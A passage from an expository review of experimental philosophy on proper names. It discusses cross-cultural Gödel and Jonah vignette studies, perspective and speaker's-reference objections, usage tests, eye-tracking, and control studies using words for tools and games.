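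The gap already exists at age seven, so late schooling cannot cause it. Li and colleagues consider whether politeness might explain it, since Chinese participants may be more reluctant to contradict Emily. But Chinese adults rejected 99% of the clearly false sentences, and the two countries did not differ reliably on the sentences with clear answers. Politeness could still decide the answer for someone who sees both readings of the name. The researchers also consider a difference in perspective-taking, since earlier work had found that Chinese adults and children adopt another person's point of view more readily than Americans do. Emily believes that Pickles won, so a participant who adopts her point of view will judge her sentence true. Li later tested this idea directly.

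### Newer replications

Psychologists outside this debate have also repeated the experiment. *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks* included a task adapted from research on children, in which adults decide whether a name in a story refers to the character who bears it or to the one who did the deed. Carstensen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive diversity in context*, report that only five of the 12 tasks, including the one about names, gave robust differences between the two countries in the expected direction. Because the same team failed to reproduce much else with the same methods, it is harder to dismiss the finding about names as an artefact of a field with low standards.

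Researchers have since tested a wider range of cases on more than 2,000 Mandarin speakers in five online replications, and compared their answers with those of English speakers in earlier studies. Only the Gödel story reliably produced a large cultural gap. Jonah stories and Putnam's Twin Earth case about the word "water" did not do so consistently.

This pattern is evidence against the simplest reading of the 2004 study, that Chinese speakers use names descriptively and American speakers do not. If that were so, the two groups should also differ on the Jonah stories, unless Machery and colleagues were right that charity kept both groups from giving the descriptivist answer there. Even if they were right, the gap depends on one plot, in which a character credits one person with something the reader knows another person did. The same results would appear if the two groups understood questions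 about such a character differently, even if their names referred in the same way.

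## Did people answer the question that was meant?

At the end of a Gödel story, participants say whom John is "talking about" when he uses the name. Machery and colleagues wanted to know which man the name refers to in John's language, but participants can understand the question in other ways. They may answer from what John believes rather than from what the story says. Or they may name the man John has in mind, who need not be the man the name refers to. In either case, they could choose the real discoverer, and so count as descriptivists, even though they agree with Kripke about names.

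### What John knows and what the reader knows

The reader knows that Schmidt proved the theorem, but John does not. In *A New Perspective Concerning Experiments on Semantic Intuitions*, Sytsma and Livengood (2010) argued that this creates a perspective ambiguity, because participants cannot tell whether to answer from what John knows or from what the narrator knows. The reader would apply the description "the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic" to Schmidt, but John would apply it to Gödel. So a participant who puts herself in John's place may choose that answer because she thinks John is talking about Gödel.

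To test the idea, Sytsma and Livengood reworded the question but kept the story the same. They asked some people whom John *thinks* he is talking about and others whom he is *actually* talking about. Among Americans, 22% gave the causal-historical answer to the "thinks" version and 57% to the "actually" version, compared with 39% for the original wording. The researchers also asked people to explain their choices. Of those who still chose the real discoverer in the "actually" version, only about a quarter gave an explanation that could express a descriptivist view. Most of the others were thinking about what John believed.

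They therefore wrote a fourth version that made John's ignorance explicit. In it, the real discoverer had made the discovery "unbeknownst to John", and the thief was the person widely believed to have made it. About 74% gave the causal-historical answer. When the researchers gave each participant all four versions, the shares of causal-historical answers followed the same order.

Sytsma and Livengood concluded that the ambiguity accounts for much of the variation in the 2004 results. That may be true of the Americans, but their study tested nobody in East Asia. The fourth version made the point of view clear, but it also described the thief as the man people credit with the discovery. John himself could attach that description to the name "Gödel", so some participants who decide by description may have chosen the thief for that reason. Such wording does not always have this effect. Machery,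 Olivola and de Blanc (2009) asked an almost identical question about Ivy and Tsu Ch'ung Chih, and their results were close to those of 2004.

### The same questions in Japan

Sytsma and another group of researchers then put all four questions to Japanese speakers in Japanese and, again, to Americans in English. The table gives the share of causal-historical answers in these samples, with the earlier American results alongside. The figures in the last two columns are approximate.

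| Question | Sytsma and Livengood, separate groups | Sytsma and Livengood, same people | Later Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 39% | 43% | 55% | 30% |
| Whom John thinks he is talking about | 22% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Whom John is actually talking about | 57% | 57% | 57% | 39% |
| The same, with John's ignorance made explicit | 74% | 74% | 69% | 41% |

The Americans' answers again depended heavily on the wording, while the Japanese answers hardly changed. The small rise down the last column could be due to chance. A shift as large as the American one would probably have been statistically significant, as it was in 928 of 1,000 simulated experiments with the same numbers of Japanese participants.

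The researchers also checked the translation by translating the Japanese text back into English and giving it to a third group, also American. About a fifth of them gave the causal-historical answer to the "thinks" version and about two-thirds to the "actually" version, so the Japanese text had kept the contrast. The fourth version translated less well. "Unbeknownst to John" had become something like "John does not know this", and fewer Americans gave the causal-historical answer to the retranslated question than to the original English one. The other three versions showed no such problem.

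The researchers concluded that the cultural difference persists when the question is clear, but the second row of the table allows for another explanation. When the question was about what John thinks, Americans and Japanese participants answered alike. They differed only in the other rows, where the Americans' answers shifted away from John's point of view and the Japanese participants' answers did not. We would expect this pattern if most Japanese participants judged by description, but also if most took John's point of view whatever the wording.

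### Emily, her teacher and Kermit

Li thought that perspective was the cause and that rewording didn't control it well enough. The word "actually" does little to clarify whose knowledge counts. A participant who thinks that John takes Gödel to be the discoverer can still say that John is actually talking about the discoverer.

Work in psychology gave Li a reason to expect a cultural difference. In an experiment by Wu and Keysar (2007), a participant and a partner sat on opposite sides of a grid of objects, some of which the partner could not see. The partner might ask for "the small candle" when the participant could also see a smaller one hidden from the partner. Chinese participants were much better than Americans at ignoring the hidden object. A later analysis found that the Chinese participants were also drawn to it at first, but recovered sooner. In another experiment, bilingual students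 in Hong Kong made more mistakes of this kind after seeing American cultural symbols than after seeing Chinese ones.

So Li wrote new stories in which the plot, rather than the wording of the question, settles the point of view. In one, a strong but shy man called Basil builds a hospital for the town of Newrock in a single night and leaves for good. The next morning the mayor finds a builder called Flint inside and tells everyone that Flint built it. Flint cannot hear or speak, so he can't correct the mistake. Years later, Emily learns at school that Flint built the hospital, and she never hears anything else about him.

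One group of participants read that Emily tells her father that Flint built the hospital, and then said whether she was right. This version is ambiguous in the same way as the Gödel story. A second group read that she gives the same answer in class to a teacher who shares her false belief, and said whether the teacher would give her extra credit. For a third group, the speaker was Kermit, a clever puppet who has read the whole story but still says that Flint built the hospital, and participants said whether Kermit was right. Each of the 116 American and 102 Chinese participants was in one group. The table shows how often they answered "no", which is the causal-historical answer in Emily's case.

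| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Is Emily right? | 90% | 32% |
| Will the teacher give Emily credit? | 33% | 23% |
| Is Kermit right? | 95% | 85% |

Chinese and American participants gave very different answers about Emily, but their answers were nearly the same in the other two versions. The Chinese participants' answers about Emily did not differ significantly from their answers about the teacher, and the Americans' answers about Emily did not differ significantly from their answers about Kermit. In a second experiment, Li gave 73 Chinese participants one story of each type. They answered "no" 44% of the time about Emily, 12% about the teacher and 77% about Kermit, so individuals can change their point of view from one story to the next.

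The versions with the teacher and Kermit don't test which theory of reference people follow, because both theories predict the same answers. The teacher will reward an answer she believes, whatever the name refers to. Kermit knows that Flint merely walked into a finished hospital, so what he says is false on either theory. These versions only show that people in both countries can keep track of who knows what.

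The reasons people gave are better evidence. A descriptivist who thinks Emily is right should say that by "Flint" she means whoever built the hospital, who was Basil. In both countries, those who thought she was right mostly said instead that she was repeating what she had learned. One wrote, "We cannot blame the innocent people. From Emily's perspective, she is right." This participant may have taken "right" to mean "not at fault". Neither Emily's innocence nor her point of view is a reason to think that "Flint" refers to Basil.

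The size of the gap over Emily is less reliable. The Americans were paid online workers averaging about 38 years old, while the Chinese participants were recruited through a social media platform and averaged between 20 and 25. Differences in age or survey experience may have added to any cultural difference.

A difference in perspective could also explain why the gap appears in Gödel stories and not in Jonah stories. In the Jonah story about Attila, participants choose between a gentle nobleman called Raditra and a fictional person. The German student believes in a real and merciless king, so neither answer matches his belief, and taking his point of view gives participants no reason to prefer the descriptivist answer. In the Gödel story, one of the answers repeats John's belief about Gödel almost word for word.

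Even if this explanation is correct, it doesn't follow that names have two meanings, one for each point of view. D'Agruma's *An experimental defense of the causal-historical theory of reference for proper names* draws on his 2023 critical notice of Li's later book on names, where he asked whether one can infer from a difference in perspective that names are ambiguous. The sentence "Emily is right" can be ambiguous while "Flint" refers to one man throughout.

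### The name or the speaker

Other critics thought that participants might be saying whom the speaker was talking about, not whom the name refers to. The philosophers Kirk Ludwig (2007) and Max Deutsch (2009) raised this objection, and Heck's *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference, and Intuition* developed it at length. Kripke's two speakers who mistake Smith for Jones are in one sense talking about Smith. Participants who take "talking about" in that sense may choose Schmidt because John is interested in whoever proved the theorem, even if they don't think the name "Gödel" refers to Schmidt when John uses it.

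Machery and Stephen Stich replied in 2012 that participants could not have understood the question this way. To work out whom a speaker has in mind, one needs to know what he said and when, but the Gödel story contains no particular remark by John. In their view, the question could only be about the name in general.

Heck answered with a story that has the same features. Ten-year-old Grace believes her neighbour Bob's false tales of having been a professional baseball player. Lily, whom Grace has never met, lives in the same building, Laughing Pines, and really did play professionally. Participants had to say whether Grace means Bob or Lily by "the baseball player who lives at Laughing Pines". The phrase fits only Lily, and the story contains no particular remark by Grace, yet 38 of 39 people chose Bob.

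That result defeats the argument that such a question can only be about the words. It is weaker evidence about what people did with the Gödel story, because Grace knows Bob and has heard his tales, while John has never come across Schmidt. Heck suggests people answer such questions by imagining something the character might typically say. If all John has heard about Gödel is that he proved the theorem, they may imagine him saying that Gödel must have studied hard, and then it is natural to think he is talking about whoever proved the theorem.

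Deutsch, who had helped to raise the objection, joined Machery and Sytsma to test it. They first asked whom John is actually talking about, "regardless of who he intends to be talking about". This wording made little difference to the answers. Heck doubted that ordinary people would take such a phrase as an instruction to consider only the name, and tried a similar one on 43 first-year university students. In Heck's story, two people on a deck mistake a hired pool cleaner for their neighbour Smith and ask what Smith is doing. The students were asked whom the two are actually talking about, regardless of whom they intend to be talking about. The name refers to the neighbour, but 23 of the 43 chose the pool cleaner. Some of the students suspected a riddle or a trick.

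Machery, Sytsma and Deutsch also changed the story. John now tells his roommate that Gödel probably got a huge number of awards from mathematical societies. Schmidt died before the theorem appeared, so only the thief could have won awards for it. The researchers reasoned that John must have the thief in mind, so participants answering about John's intentions would choose the thief, and anyone who chose the real discoverer must be answering about the name. Among the Americans, 74% chose the thief, compared with 56% of the Chinese participants.

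Heck objected that John has more than one intention. John believes that one man proved the theorem, published it and is called Gödel, so he intends to talk about the man who proved it and also about the man who published it. He can't do both, because they are different men, but he doesn't know that. A participant thinking only of John's intentions could therefore choose either man, depending on which intention she thinks is more important. The remark about awards may draw attention to the man who became famous, which would explain why more people chose the thief than in 2004.

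Heck's argument undermines the inference that Machery, Sytsma and Deutsch drew from the awards story. But it also makes the objection very hard to test, because Heck can attribute either answer to one of John's intentions. Heck even considers it possible that every participant in these experiments answered about the speaker. Heck concludes that the experiments give us no reason to believe in a cultural difference about semantic reference, but not that the cultural difference is unreal.

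The objection also needs a reason why East Asians would read the question as being about the speaker more often than Westerners do. Guirado (2020), in *The Ambiguity Problem in Experimental Semantics*, proposes several. Research on surveys suggests that East Asian respondents pay more attention to what the questioner already knows. Because the story uses "Gödel" for Gödel, they may find it redundant to answer that the name refers to him, and conclude that the researcher is asking something else. They may also be reluctant to seem to credit a suspected murderer with a great discovery. These are reasonable guesses drawn from research on other surveys, but nobody had tested them on the Gödel story when Guirado made them.

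### The people who choose the real discoverer

In two later experiments, reported in *Kripkeans of the world, unite!*, Islam and Baggio looked more closely at participants who reject the causal-historical answer. They gave modified stories to people from Norway and Bangladesh, 75 of whom read them in English and 60 in their own languages. Nearly all the participants who departed from the causal-historical answer without being consistent descriptivists responded as expected of people who consider what the speaker has in mind.

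Islam and Baggio conclude that the variation is real, and that one broadly Kripkean theory can explain it by distinguishing semantic reference from speaker's reference. People in both countries could then use names in the same way but differ in how much weight they give to speaker's reference. However, the samples were small, and a theory with two kinds of reference can accommodate more answers than a theory with one, so some of its better fit is to be expected. The experiment also does not directly repeat the comparison between the United States and Hong Kong, because Bangladesh is in South Asia.

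An online survey published in 2021 examined why fewer than 60% of Westerners had given the causal-historical answer in most experiments. The researchers put the 2004 question to 398 Italian speakers, and 138 (35%) chose the real discoverer, the descriptivist answer. When asked whether they had meant the person John *believes* to have made the discovery, 77 of the 138 said yes, so their answers were about John's belief and do not support descriptivism.

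The other 61 said no. The researchers asked them whether they would agree with John if he said that Gödel is a mathematical genius. They then asked the 55 who said yes what they understood John to be saying. Fifty chose "Whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic is a mathematical genius", three chose the same statement about Schmidt, and two chose the one about Gödel. The researchers had expected descriptivists to choose Schmidt, so they concluded that hardly any of the 398 were descriptivists. They thought the 50 had imagined John setting aside the name's usual meaning and using it for whoever did the work. Kripke accepted that speakers sometimes do this.

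The last step is the weakest. On Russell's version of descriptivism, a name is an abbreviated description, and a sentence containing it is about whoever fits that description. A follower of Russell would therefore choose the "whoever" statement too. Participants also had an obvious reason not to choose the statement about Schmidt, since John has never heard of him. So the number of Italians who judged the name by description could be anywhere from three to 61 (15% of the sample). Even the upper figure depends on the 77 who said yes to a leading question. Some of them may have accepted an interpretation they had not thought of when they first answered.

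The 2021 researchers also disagreed with Heck about what to call these answers. In Kripke's example, the speakers can see Smith, so they want to talk about a particular man. John has never met or heard of Schmidt, so the researchers think he can't have Schmidt in mind, and his speaker's reference can't be Schmidt. If John really used "Gödel" as a name for whoever proved the theorem, Schmidt would be its semantic referent, as descriptivism says. Heck borrowed the phrase "have in mind" from the philosopher Keith Donnellan and accepts that Donnellan used it only for people the speaker is acquainted with, but maintains that the argument does not depend on this. Both sides agree that a participant can choose the real discoverer without thinking that the name refers to Schmidt.

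### What is left of the difference

Rewording the question to fix the point of view does not remove the gap between cultures. The gap between Americans and Japanese was about 25 points with the original wording and 28 points with the fullest clarification. Van Dongen and colleagues found a gap of similar size when they pooled the clarified Gödel stories. Anyone who attributes the gap to point of view has to argue, as Li does, that participants ignored the clarification.

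The gap shrinks to about ten points when the story fixes the point of view, but in those stories the descriptivist and Kripkean theories predict the same answer. Perspective is a good explanation of the gap, and the reasons people gave and the lack of a gap in Jonah stories also support it. To prove it, researchers would need a story in which the point of view is clear and the two theories still predict different answers.

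Chinese and American participants also differed in studies designed to rule out speaker's reference. In the awards story the difference was 18 points, though a majority in both countries chose the thief. If that story works as Machery, Sytsma and Deutsch intended, a little under half of the Chinese participants and a quarter of the Americans disagreed with Kripke about the name. If Heck is right, we cannot tell how many participants disagreed with him.

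Much of the disagreement among Westerners seems to come from how people understood the question. In Sytsma and Livengood's experiments, 61% of Americans chose the real discoverer when given the original wording, and 26% when given the fullest clarification. The Italian follow-up questions cut the share from 35% to at most 15%, if participants reported their reasoning accurately. These experiments therefore support Kripke's verdict among Westerners better than the 2004 result did, though the remaining minority's answers haven't been explained away. Nobody has asked East Asian participants the Italian follow-up questions, so we don't know how much those questions would reduce their share.

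## How do people use names in practice?

However carefully researchers word the Gödel question, participants answer it by giving an opinion about whom John is talking about. Martí (2008), in *Against Semantic Multiculturalism*, argued that the 2004 experiment therefore does not show that speakers in some cultures use names descriptively. A participant might reflect on the name, compare John's description with the name's history, and report which seems to her to settle whom he is talking about. Her answer would show which theory she finds attractive, but that may not match how she uses names. Frege and Russell, for example, found descriptivism attractive but presumably used names like everyone else.

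Martí proposed a new ending for the story. The fraud comes to light, and John exclaims that it is a sad day because "we have found out that Gödel was a thief and a liar". Participants then say what they think of his reaction. His remark should make sense to those who use "Gödel" for the man who took the manuscript, but baffle those who use it for whoever proved the theorem, because to them John is insulting the victim of the theft. Someone who replies "John's right, Gödel was a thief" has used the name without giving any opinion about reference. Linguists call this method elicited production.

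Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, share Martí's worry but put it differently. The 2004 participants were asked whom John refers to, not what makes him refer to that person, so they were not judging theories. But knowing a language does not make someone a good judge of how its words refer, just as people can speak grammatically and be wrong about grammar. Speaking and understanding are fast and mostly unconscious, while an opinion about whom John means is a separate judgment that may be mistaken. Researchers have to compare such opinions with use to know whether they are reliable, so they need to measure use anyway.

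Edouard Machery replied in 2014 that linguists routinely rely on speakers' judgments, for instance about whether a sentence is acceptable, and that it is arbitrary to forbid philosophers to do the same. Devitt and Porot answer that linguists also study recorded speech, elicited production, reaction times, eye movements and brain activity.

### Judging a sentence true or false

Machery, Olivola and de Blanc (2009) made the first attempt to answer Martí's objection. They gave participants the story of Ivy and Tsu Ch'ung Chih. Some participants said whom Ivy is talking about. Others made a truth-value judgment about whether Ivy's claim "Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a great astronomer" is true or false. "True" is the descriptivist answer, because only the robbed astronomer was great. The table gives the share of causal-historical answers, as D'Agruma reports them. The American figures come from a later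 round.

| Country | True or false? | Whom is Ivy talking about? |
|---|---|---|
| India | 67% | 58% |
| France | 56% | 48% |
| Mongolia | 66% | 56% |
| United States | 64% | 67% |

The difference between the two tasks was not statistically significant in any country. Machery and his co-authors concluded that people's use of names matches their opinions about reference, so the cultural gap found in 2004 would probably appear in use as well. That conclusion goes a little beyond the data, because in three of the four countries the causal-historical share was eight to ten points higher when people judged the sentence, and a larger experiment might have shown this difference to be real.

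Devitt and Porot think the theory of reference is in serious trouble if use varies this much. People could use a name differently in different contexts because it has two meanings, but these participants disagreed about one name in one story. It is also hard to believe that every country contains two groups whose names work by different rules. We would probably have to conclude that reference plays no part in the meaning of names.

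Martí did not accept that the new task measured use, because participants still had to reflect on Ivy's use of the name without using it themselves. Devitt and Porot disagree. If Jill says it is raining and Jack replies "That's true", Jack has in effect said that it is raining. Likewise, a participant who answers "true" has said of someone that he was a great astronomer. Since the participant knows the story, she must have taken the name to refer to the man who was robbed, and she needs no opinion about reference to do this. "False" is less informative, because a participant might also choose it if she couldn't tell whom Ivy meant. Devitt and Porot call the method a slightly imperfect test of use, since the experimenter supplies the sentence, which may influence the participant.

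Filippo Domaneschi and Massimiliano Vignolo (2020) found a more serious fault, which D'Agruma describes in detail. Truth-value judgments have the same perspective ambiguity as the question about John. A participant who takes the name to refer to the thief may still call Ivy's claim true because it is true as far as Ivy knows.

Domaneschi and Vignolo gave Italian speakers a short version of the story about the Super Dog Race, in which Max wins, everyone credits Pickles, and Emily tells her father that Pickles won. Forty-two percent of participants called her claim true. Those who did then chose between two explanations. One was that Pickles did not win, but Emily believes he did because her teacher told her so. The other was that she uses "Pickles" to talk about the dog that really won. Three-quarters chose the first explanation, so only about one in ten of all participants called the claim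 true for a descriptivist reason.

D'Agruma points out that participants answering the follow-up question have to reflect on how Emily uses a name, which is what Martí wanted to avoid. But the first explanation opens with the words "Pickles did not win", so participants who accepted it were themselves using "Pickles" for the dog that came second. A descriptivist can reply that they did so only because they had read the whole story and knew which dog was which. Descriptivists can give the same reply whenever participants use the name themselves.

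### Asking for people's own words

Devitt and Porot recruited 256 people, whom they describe as Americans, through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 215 who passed an attention check. Each person read one story and answered one question.

They rewrote the story about Tsu Ch'ung Chih to leave out Ivy and describe what students in Hong Kong learn. They also stopped using the name after introducing "a man called 'Tsu Ch'ung Chih'". In earlier versions, the narrator said that Tsu Ch'ung Chih did not really make the discovery. Nobody who uses the name to refer to whoever made the discovery would say that, so the wording was biased against descriptivism.

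In the production test, participants wrote their opinion of Tsu Ch'ung Chih. Devitt and Porot counted an unfavourable opinion as causal-historical and a favourable one as descriptivist, since someone who writes favourably seems to have the real discoverer in mind.

In their second story, a Jonah case, Belgian schoolchildren learn that a man called Ambiorix led the Gauls against the Romans and killed scores of legionaries single-handedly. But the leader known by that name in ancient times never fought the Romans. He was a popular general and peacetime leader, and his friends made up the tales. Participants in the production test wrote what Belgian history books should now say about Ambiorix. According to D2, the books should say that he did not exist, because nobody fits the tales.

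Other participants judged whether sentences were true or false, and another group said whom the name refers to. The table shows the share of answers inconsistent with descriptivism, with the number of participants in brackets.

| Task | Tsu Ch'ung Chih | Ambiorix |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 95% (20) | 100% (14) |
| Sentence that descriptivists should call true | 95% (22) | 67% (21) |
| Sentence that descriptivists should call false | 81% (31) | 96% (26) |
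| Opinion about whom the name refers to | 80% (20) | 92% (24) |
| Follow-up: production, addressed to someone from Hong Kong | 89% (19) | – |
| Follow-up: sentence reworded | – | 81% (32) |
| Follow-up: opinion question repeated | 90% (30) | – |

Devitt and Porot ran eight tests of use, not counting the opinion questions, and seven gave results clearly against descriptivism. In the eighth, a third of the participants called the sentence "Ambiorix is a legendary person who did not really exist" true. Devitt and Porot blame the word "legendary". It can mean "famous", and the story calls the tales legends, so some participants may have agreed with the first half of the sentence and ignored the second. In their pilot, the sentence had said "fictional", and 86% of participants rejected it. 81% rejected the shorter sentence "Ambiorix did not really exist".

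The groups were small, so the figures are rough. A result of 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true share as low as about 75%. Devitt and Porot also discarded unclear answers, including eight of the 22 about Ambiorix and eight of the 27 in the Hong Kong follow-up. Independent coders put the causal-historical share in the follow-up at 79% and 93%, compared with the researchers' own 89%. Even the lowest of these figures is well above the share for the Gödel question, on which Westerners usually split almost evenly.

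Devitt and Porot were surprised that people's opinions about reference agreed with their use of names. In their pilot, only 53% of the opinions about Tsu Ch'ung Chih had been causal-historical, although the use tests had given much the same results as in the main study. They had only slightly reworded one sentence and the question between the two rounds, and they could not explain why this should matter so much. This supports Martí's distinction, since people's opinions about reference changed with slight rewording while their use of the name stayed much the same.

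Wojtek Rostworowski raised a difficulty with this distinction. Saying that "Tsu Ch'ung Chih" refers to the thief may be just another way of saying that Tsu Ch'ung Chih is the thief. If so, participants who answer a question about what the name refers to are also using the name. Devitt and Porot doubt that ordinary people understand "refer" in this way, but do not rule it out.

Devitt and Porot could not say why they found so much more agreement than Machery, Olivola and de Blanc, though they suspected an effect of wording. Part of the reason may be that Devitt and Porot's participants judged the bare sentence "Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a great astronomer", with no character like Ivy whose point of view they could adopt. This explanation fits what Domaneschi and Vignolo found about Emily.

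### Do participants learn a new description?

Removing Ivy creates a different problem, which Devitt and Porot call the New-Meaning objection. Participants have just read that the man called Tsu Ch'ung Chih stole a discovery, so they may associate the name with "the man who stole the discovery of the solstice times". If they do, their "Tsu Ch'ung Chih" refers to the thief under D2, and they will speak ill of him. Descriptivism and the causal-historical theory therefore predict the same answer.

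Devitt and Porot think this unlikely, because a name does not acquire a new meaning whenever people learn something. When we say that Zeus does not exist, "Zeus" has to mean what it meant to those who believed in him, or the sentence would not deny what they believed. This reply works well for Ambiorix, where descriptivism should lead people to say that he never existed. They also argue that if the name had acquired a second meaning, participants would have distinguished two men and written something like "but the person formerly known as Tsu Ch'ung Chih made a great discovery", which none of them did.

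In the follow-up, participants wrote what they would say about Tsu Ch'ung Chih to someone from Hong Kong. Devitt and Porot reasoned that participants would use the name as people in Hong Kong do, and 89% of the usable answers still went against descriptivism. A descriptivist can reply that someone who has learned of a fraud will naturally want to correct a person who has been taken in, and may do so by using the name in her own way. In *Do the Gödel Vignettes Involve a New Descriptivist Meaning*, D'Agruma (2025) returns to this objection in a critical discussion of the production test.

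Experimenters therefore have to choose who uses the name, and both options have a problem. If a misinformed character uses it, participants may answer from that character's point of view. If participants use it themselves, they know more than the character does, so a descriptivist can say that the description they associate with the name has changed. The Ambiorix story largely avoids the second problem, which makes it the better evidence against descriptivism, but only 14 people gave usable answers to its production question.

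Some descriptivists let speakers borrow reference from experts, and Machery argued in 2014 that evidence from use cannot refute such theories. Devitt and Porot reply that the experts in their stories are as misinformed as everyone else, so speakers who borrowed reference from them would not refer to the thief or to the real Ambiorix. Other researchers have checked whether tests like the 2004 study measure reference at all, using similar stories and questions but with words for which the causal-historical theory is false.

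### Names of people and names of places

Studies of how people use names must also distinguish semantic reference, what a name refers to, from speaker's reference, what the speaker means to refer to. Domaneschi, Vignolo and Di Paola (2017) point out in *Testing the causal theory of reference* that no theory of reference alone predicts what people will say or do. People also consider what the other person wants. If participants use a name for someone other than its bearer, they may be following a descriptivist rule, or they may be cooperating with a speaker who has made a mistake.

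In their first experiment, thirty students at the University of Genoa read short stories in Italian. In one story, the student is a detective whose employers want to find the young Marco Salvi, who is thought to have painted a famous picture. The detective discovers that the real painter is the elderly Eugenio Marini. The students then had to decide whom they would look for if someone asked them to find "the painter of *The Woman on the Beach*, Mr. Marco Salvi". They could choose a picture of a young man, a picture of an old man, or a covered box, which meant both or neither.

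Participants chose the bearer of the name 58% of the time, the person who fitted the description 27%, and the box 16%. The researchers told another group that the purpose of the search was to commission a similar painting. This group chose the bearer 17% of the time and the person who fitted the description 67%. The stated purpose changed whom it made sense to look for, but it did not change the name or its history, so it should not affect the name's referent on either theory.

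In their second experiment, 61 Italian students read ten stories, five about people and five about places, and answered two questions about each. In one story, the Swedish city of Yalmo is known as the place of the 99-days battle, but the battle took place on the nearby island of Grund. Participants first chose a picture to show where they would go if asked to go to "Yalmo, the place of the 99-days battle". They then imagined having visited that place and picked "Yalmo" or "Grund" as the name they would use for it.

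Someone who chooses the island and calls it Yalmo is using the name as descriptivism predicts. According to Domaneschi and colleagues, a person who calls it Grund instead has only guessed what the speaker wanted and doesn't think that "Yalmo" refers to the island. The percentages in the table are calculated from the researchers' published chi-squared values.

| Picture chosen | Name then used | Counted as | People | Places |
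|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer of the name | Bearer's name | Causal-historical | 57% | 32% |
| Whoever or whatever fits the description | Its own name | Speaker's reference | 31% | 49% |
| Whoever or whatever fits the description | Bearer's name | Descriptivist | 9% | 16% |
| Bearer of the name | The other name | Misunderstanding | 3% | 3% |

When the name was a person's, participants mostly chose the bearer of the name. With place names, they more often chose the place that fit the description, though they then usually called it by its own name. Domaneschi and colleagues think both kinds of name refer in the same way, but that people more readily set aside a place name in favor of what the speaker wants. They had tried to avoid descriptions that would give anyone a good reason to visit the place, and they leave the cause of the difference open.

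They conclude that both kinds of name are causal-historical. A descriptivist has two replies. First, the story tells participants the name of the island. On the descriptivist view, "Yalmo" as used in Sweden could refer to the island, but a traveller who knows the island's own name would still say she had been to Grund to avoid confusion. So the second row of the table may include some descriptivists. Second, about one in six answers about places showed the descriptivist combination, far more than the 3% that clearly came from misunderstanding. Participants in the second task also chose between two given names, which is a more restricted kind of production than Devitt and Porot's.

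### Watching people's eyes

Researchers can avoid asking for judgments by recording where people look. In these experiments, a word can draw a listener's eyes to the matching part of a display within about a fifth of a second, before she has time to form a theory about it. *Eye-tracking evidence for the causal-historical theory of reference* (Domaneschi, D'Agruma and colleagues, 2025) used this method on a Gödel story and also collected truth-value judgments.

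The eye movements followed the causal-historical prediction, but the truth-value judgments followed the descriptivist one. The researchers argue that because the two methods disagreed, they cannot both be reliable guides to reference. If eye tracking is more reliable, the results favour Kripke.

This conclusion is conditional, and a descriptivist may not accept the condition. Eye movements show what draws people's attention, and a reader who has learned from a Gödel story that one of the men is called Gödel might look at him on hearing the name for that reason alone, whatever she thinks John's use of it refers to. Both methods could also be reliable, but about different things. Research on perspective-taking, such as the experiment with the candles, suggests that listeners' first glances often reflect their own knowledge, and that they allow for the speaker's knowledge a moment later. The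 glances in the Gödel experiment might then show how the participants would use the name, while the judgments might show how things looked to a misinformed speaker.

Either way, the result counts against treating truth-value judgments as a simple measure of use, as Machery, Olivola and de Blanc did. It also counts against Devitt and Porot's expectation that such judgments would agree with more direct measures.

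### Few tests in East Asia

The 2004 study raised the question of whether people in East Asia use names differently, but most experiments on use have taken place elsewhere. Devitt and Porot tested Americans, and the production task with Yalmo and Grund tested Italian students. Neither study included East Asians. Devitt and Porot predict that use does not differ across cultures, and they call for tests in other countries. Researchers later extended usage tests to animal and plant words, but they were studying a different question.

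The limited evidence from East Asia consists of truth-value judgments. Mongolian participants in the 2009 study gave causal-historical answers about as often as Indians and Americans. In the studies that used Emily's claims about the dog race and the hospital, Chinese adults gave causal-historical answers less often than Americans. D'Agruma and Litman Huang tried to avoid the perspective ambiguity by using a Jonah story with Chinese and Italian participants. D'Agruma reports that the results supported the causal-historical theory. But East Asians and Westerners had not differed on Jonah stories before, so we can learn little from this experiment about the gap on Gödel stories.

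How much of that gap is about the use of names depends on what truth-value judgments measure. If Devitt and Porot are right that they measure use, many Chinese speakers understand names in Gödel stories differently from most Americans. If Domaneschi and Vignolo are right about the ambiguity, the Chinese participants may only have been more willing to judge Emily's claim from her point of view. A production test with Chinese speakers could help decide between these explanations, because participants would give their own opinion of Tsu Ch'ung Chih and have no character's point of view to adopt.

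## Do Gödel stories measure reference at all?

Doctors try a new medical test on healthy people as well as patients, because a test that comes out positive for both is useless. For almost twenty years, nobody ran a similar check on Gödel and Jonah stories by rewriting them around words that don't work as Kripke thinks names do. Toorman and Haukioja did this in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, and many of their participants gave causal-historical answers for those words too.

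### Tools and games in place of names

Toorman and Haukioja chose words for tools and games. They find it plausible that a tool word refers to whatever has a certain intended function, and a game word to whatever game has certain rules, regardless of which object or game people first applied the word to. So if a Gödel story measures whether people use a word's history to determine its referent, they should give few causal-historical answers to a version about a tool or a game. If they give many, something else in the story must be prompting those answers, and it may also prompt them when the word is a name.

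Toorman and Haukioja suspected two possible causes. The narrator of the 2004 story says that Gödel stole the proof, so participants who choose the thief may only be repeating the narrator. Or participants may have picked up "the man who stole the proof" as a new description, which is Devitt and Porot's New-Meaning objection. Toorman and Haukioja don't claim that their experiments confirm either explanation.

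One of Toorman and Haukioja's stories adapts Devitt and Porot's story about Tsu Ch'ung Chih. Students in Hong Kong learn that an instrument called a "magnometer" measures the strength and direction of magnetic fields, and never hear anything else about it. In fact these instruments measure the spectrum of light, and nobody has noticed the mistake. Participants judged whether it is true that a magnometer can measure the spectrum of light. Judging it true counts as the causal-historical answer, like agreeing that Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a thief. Toorman and Haukioja deliberately kept any flaws in the original stories because they were testing the method, not a theory of tool words.

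In their first experiment, 105 British people read four rewritten stories each. The participants' answers resembled those that Americans had given about names in earlier studies, and only one of the 12 versions differed significantly. But British people might have answered differently from Americans about names, so for the second experiment Toorman and Haukioja recruited 1,193 British people and gave each of them one story, either an original about a name or a rewritten one. They left out 150 people who failed an attention check. The table shows the share of causal-historical answers.

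| Story and question | Name | Tool | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Gödel story: whom is John talking about? | 74% | 49% | 31% |
| Super Dog Race | 75% | 61% | 71% |
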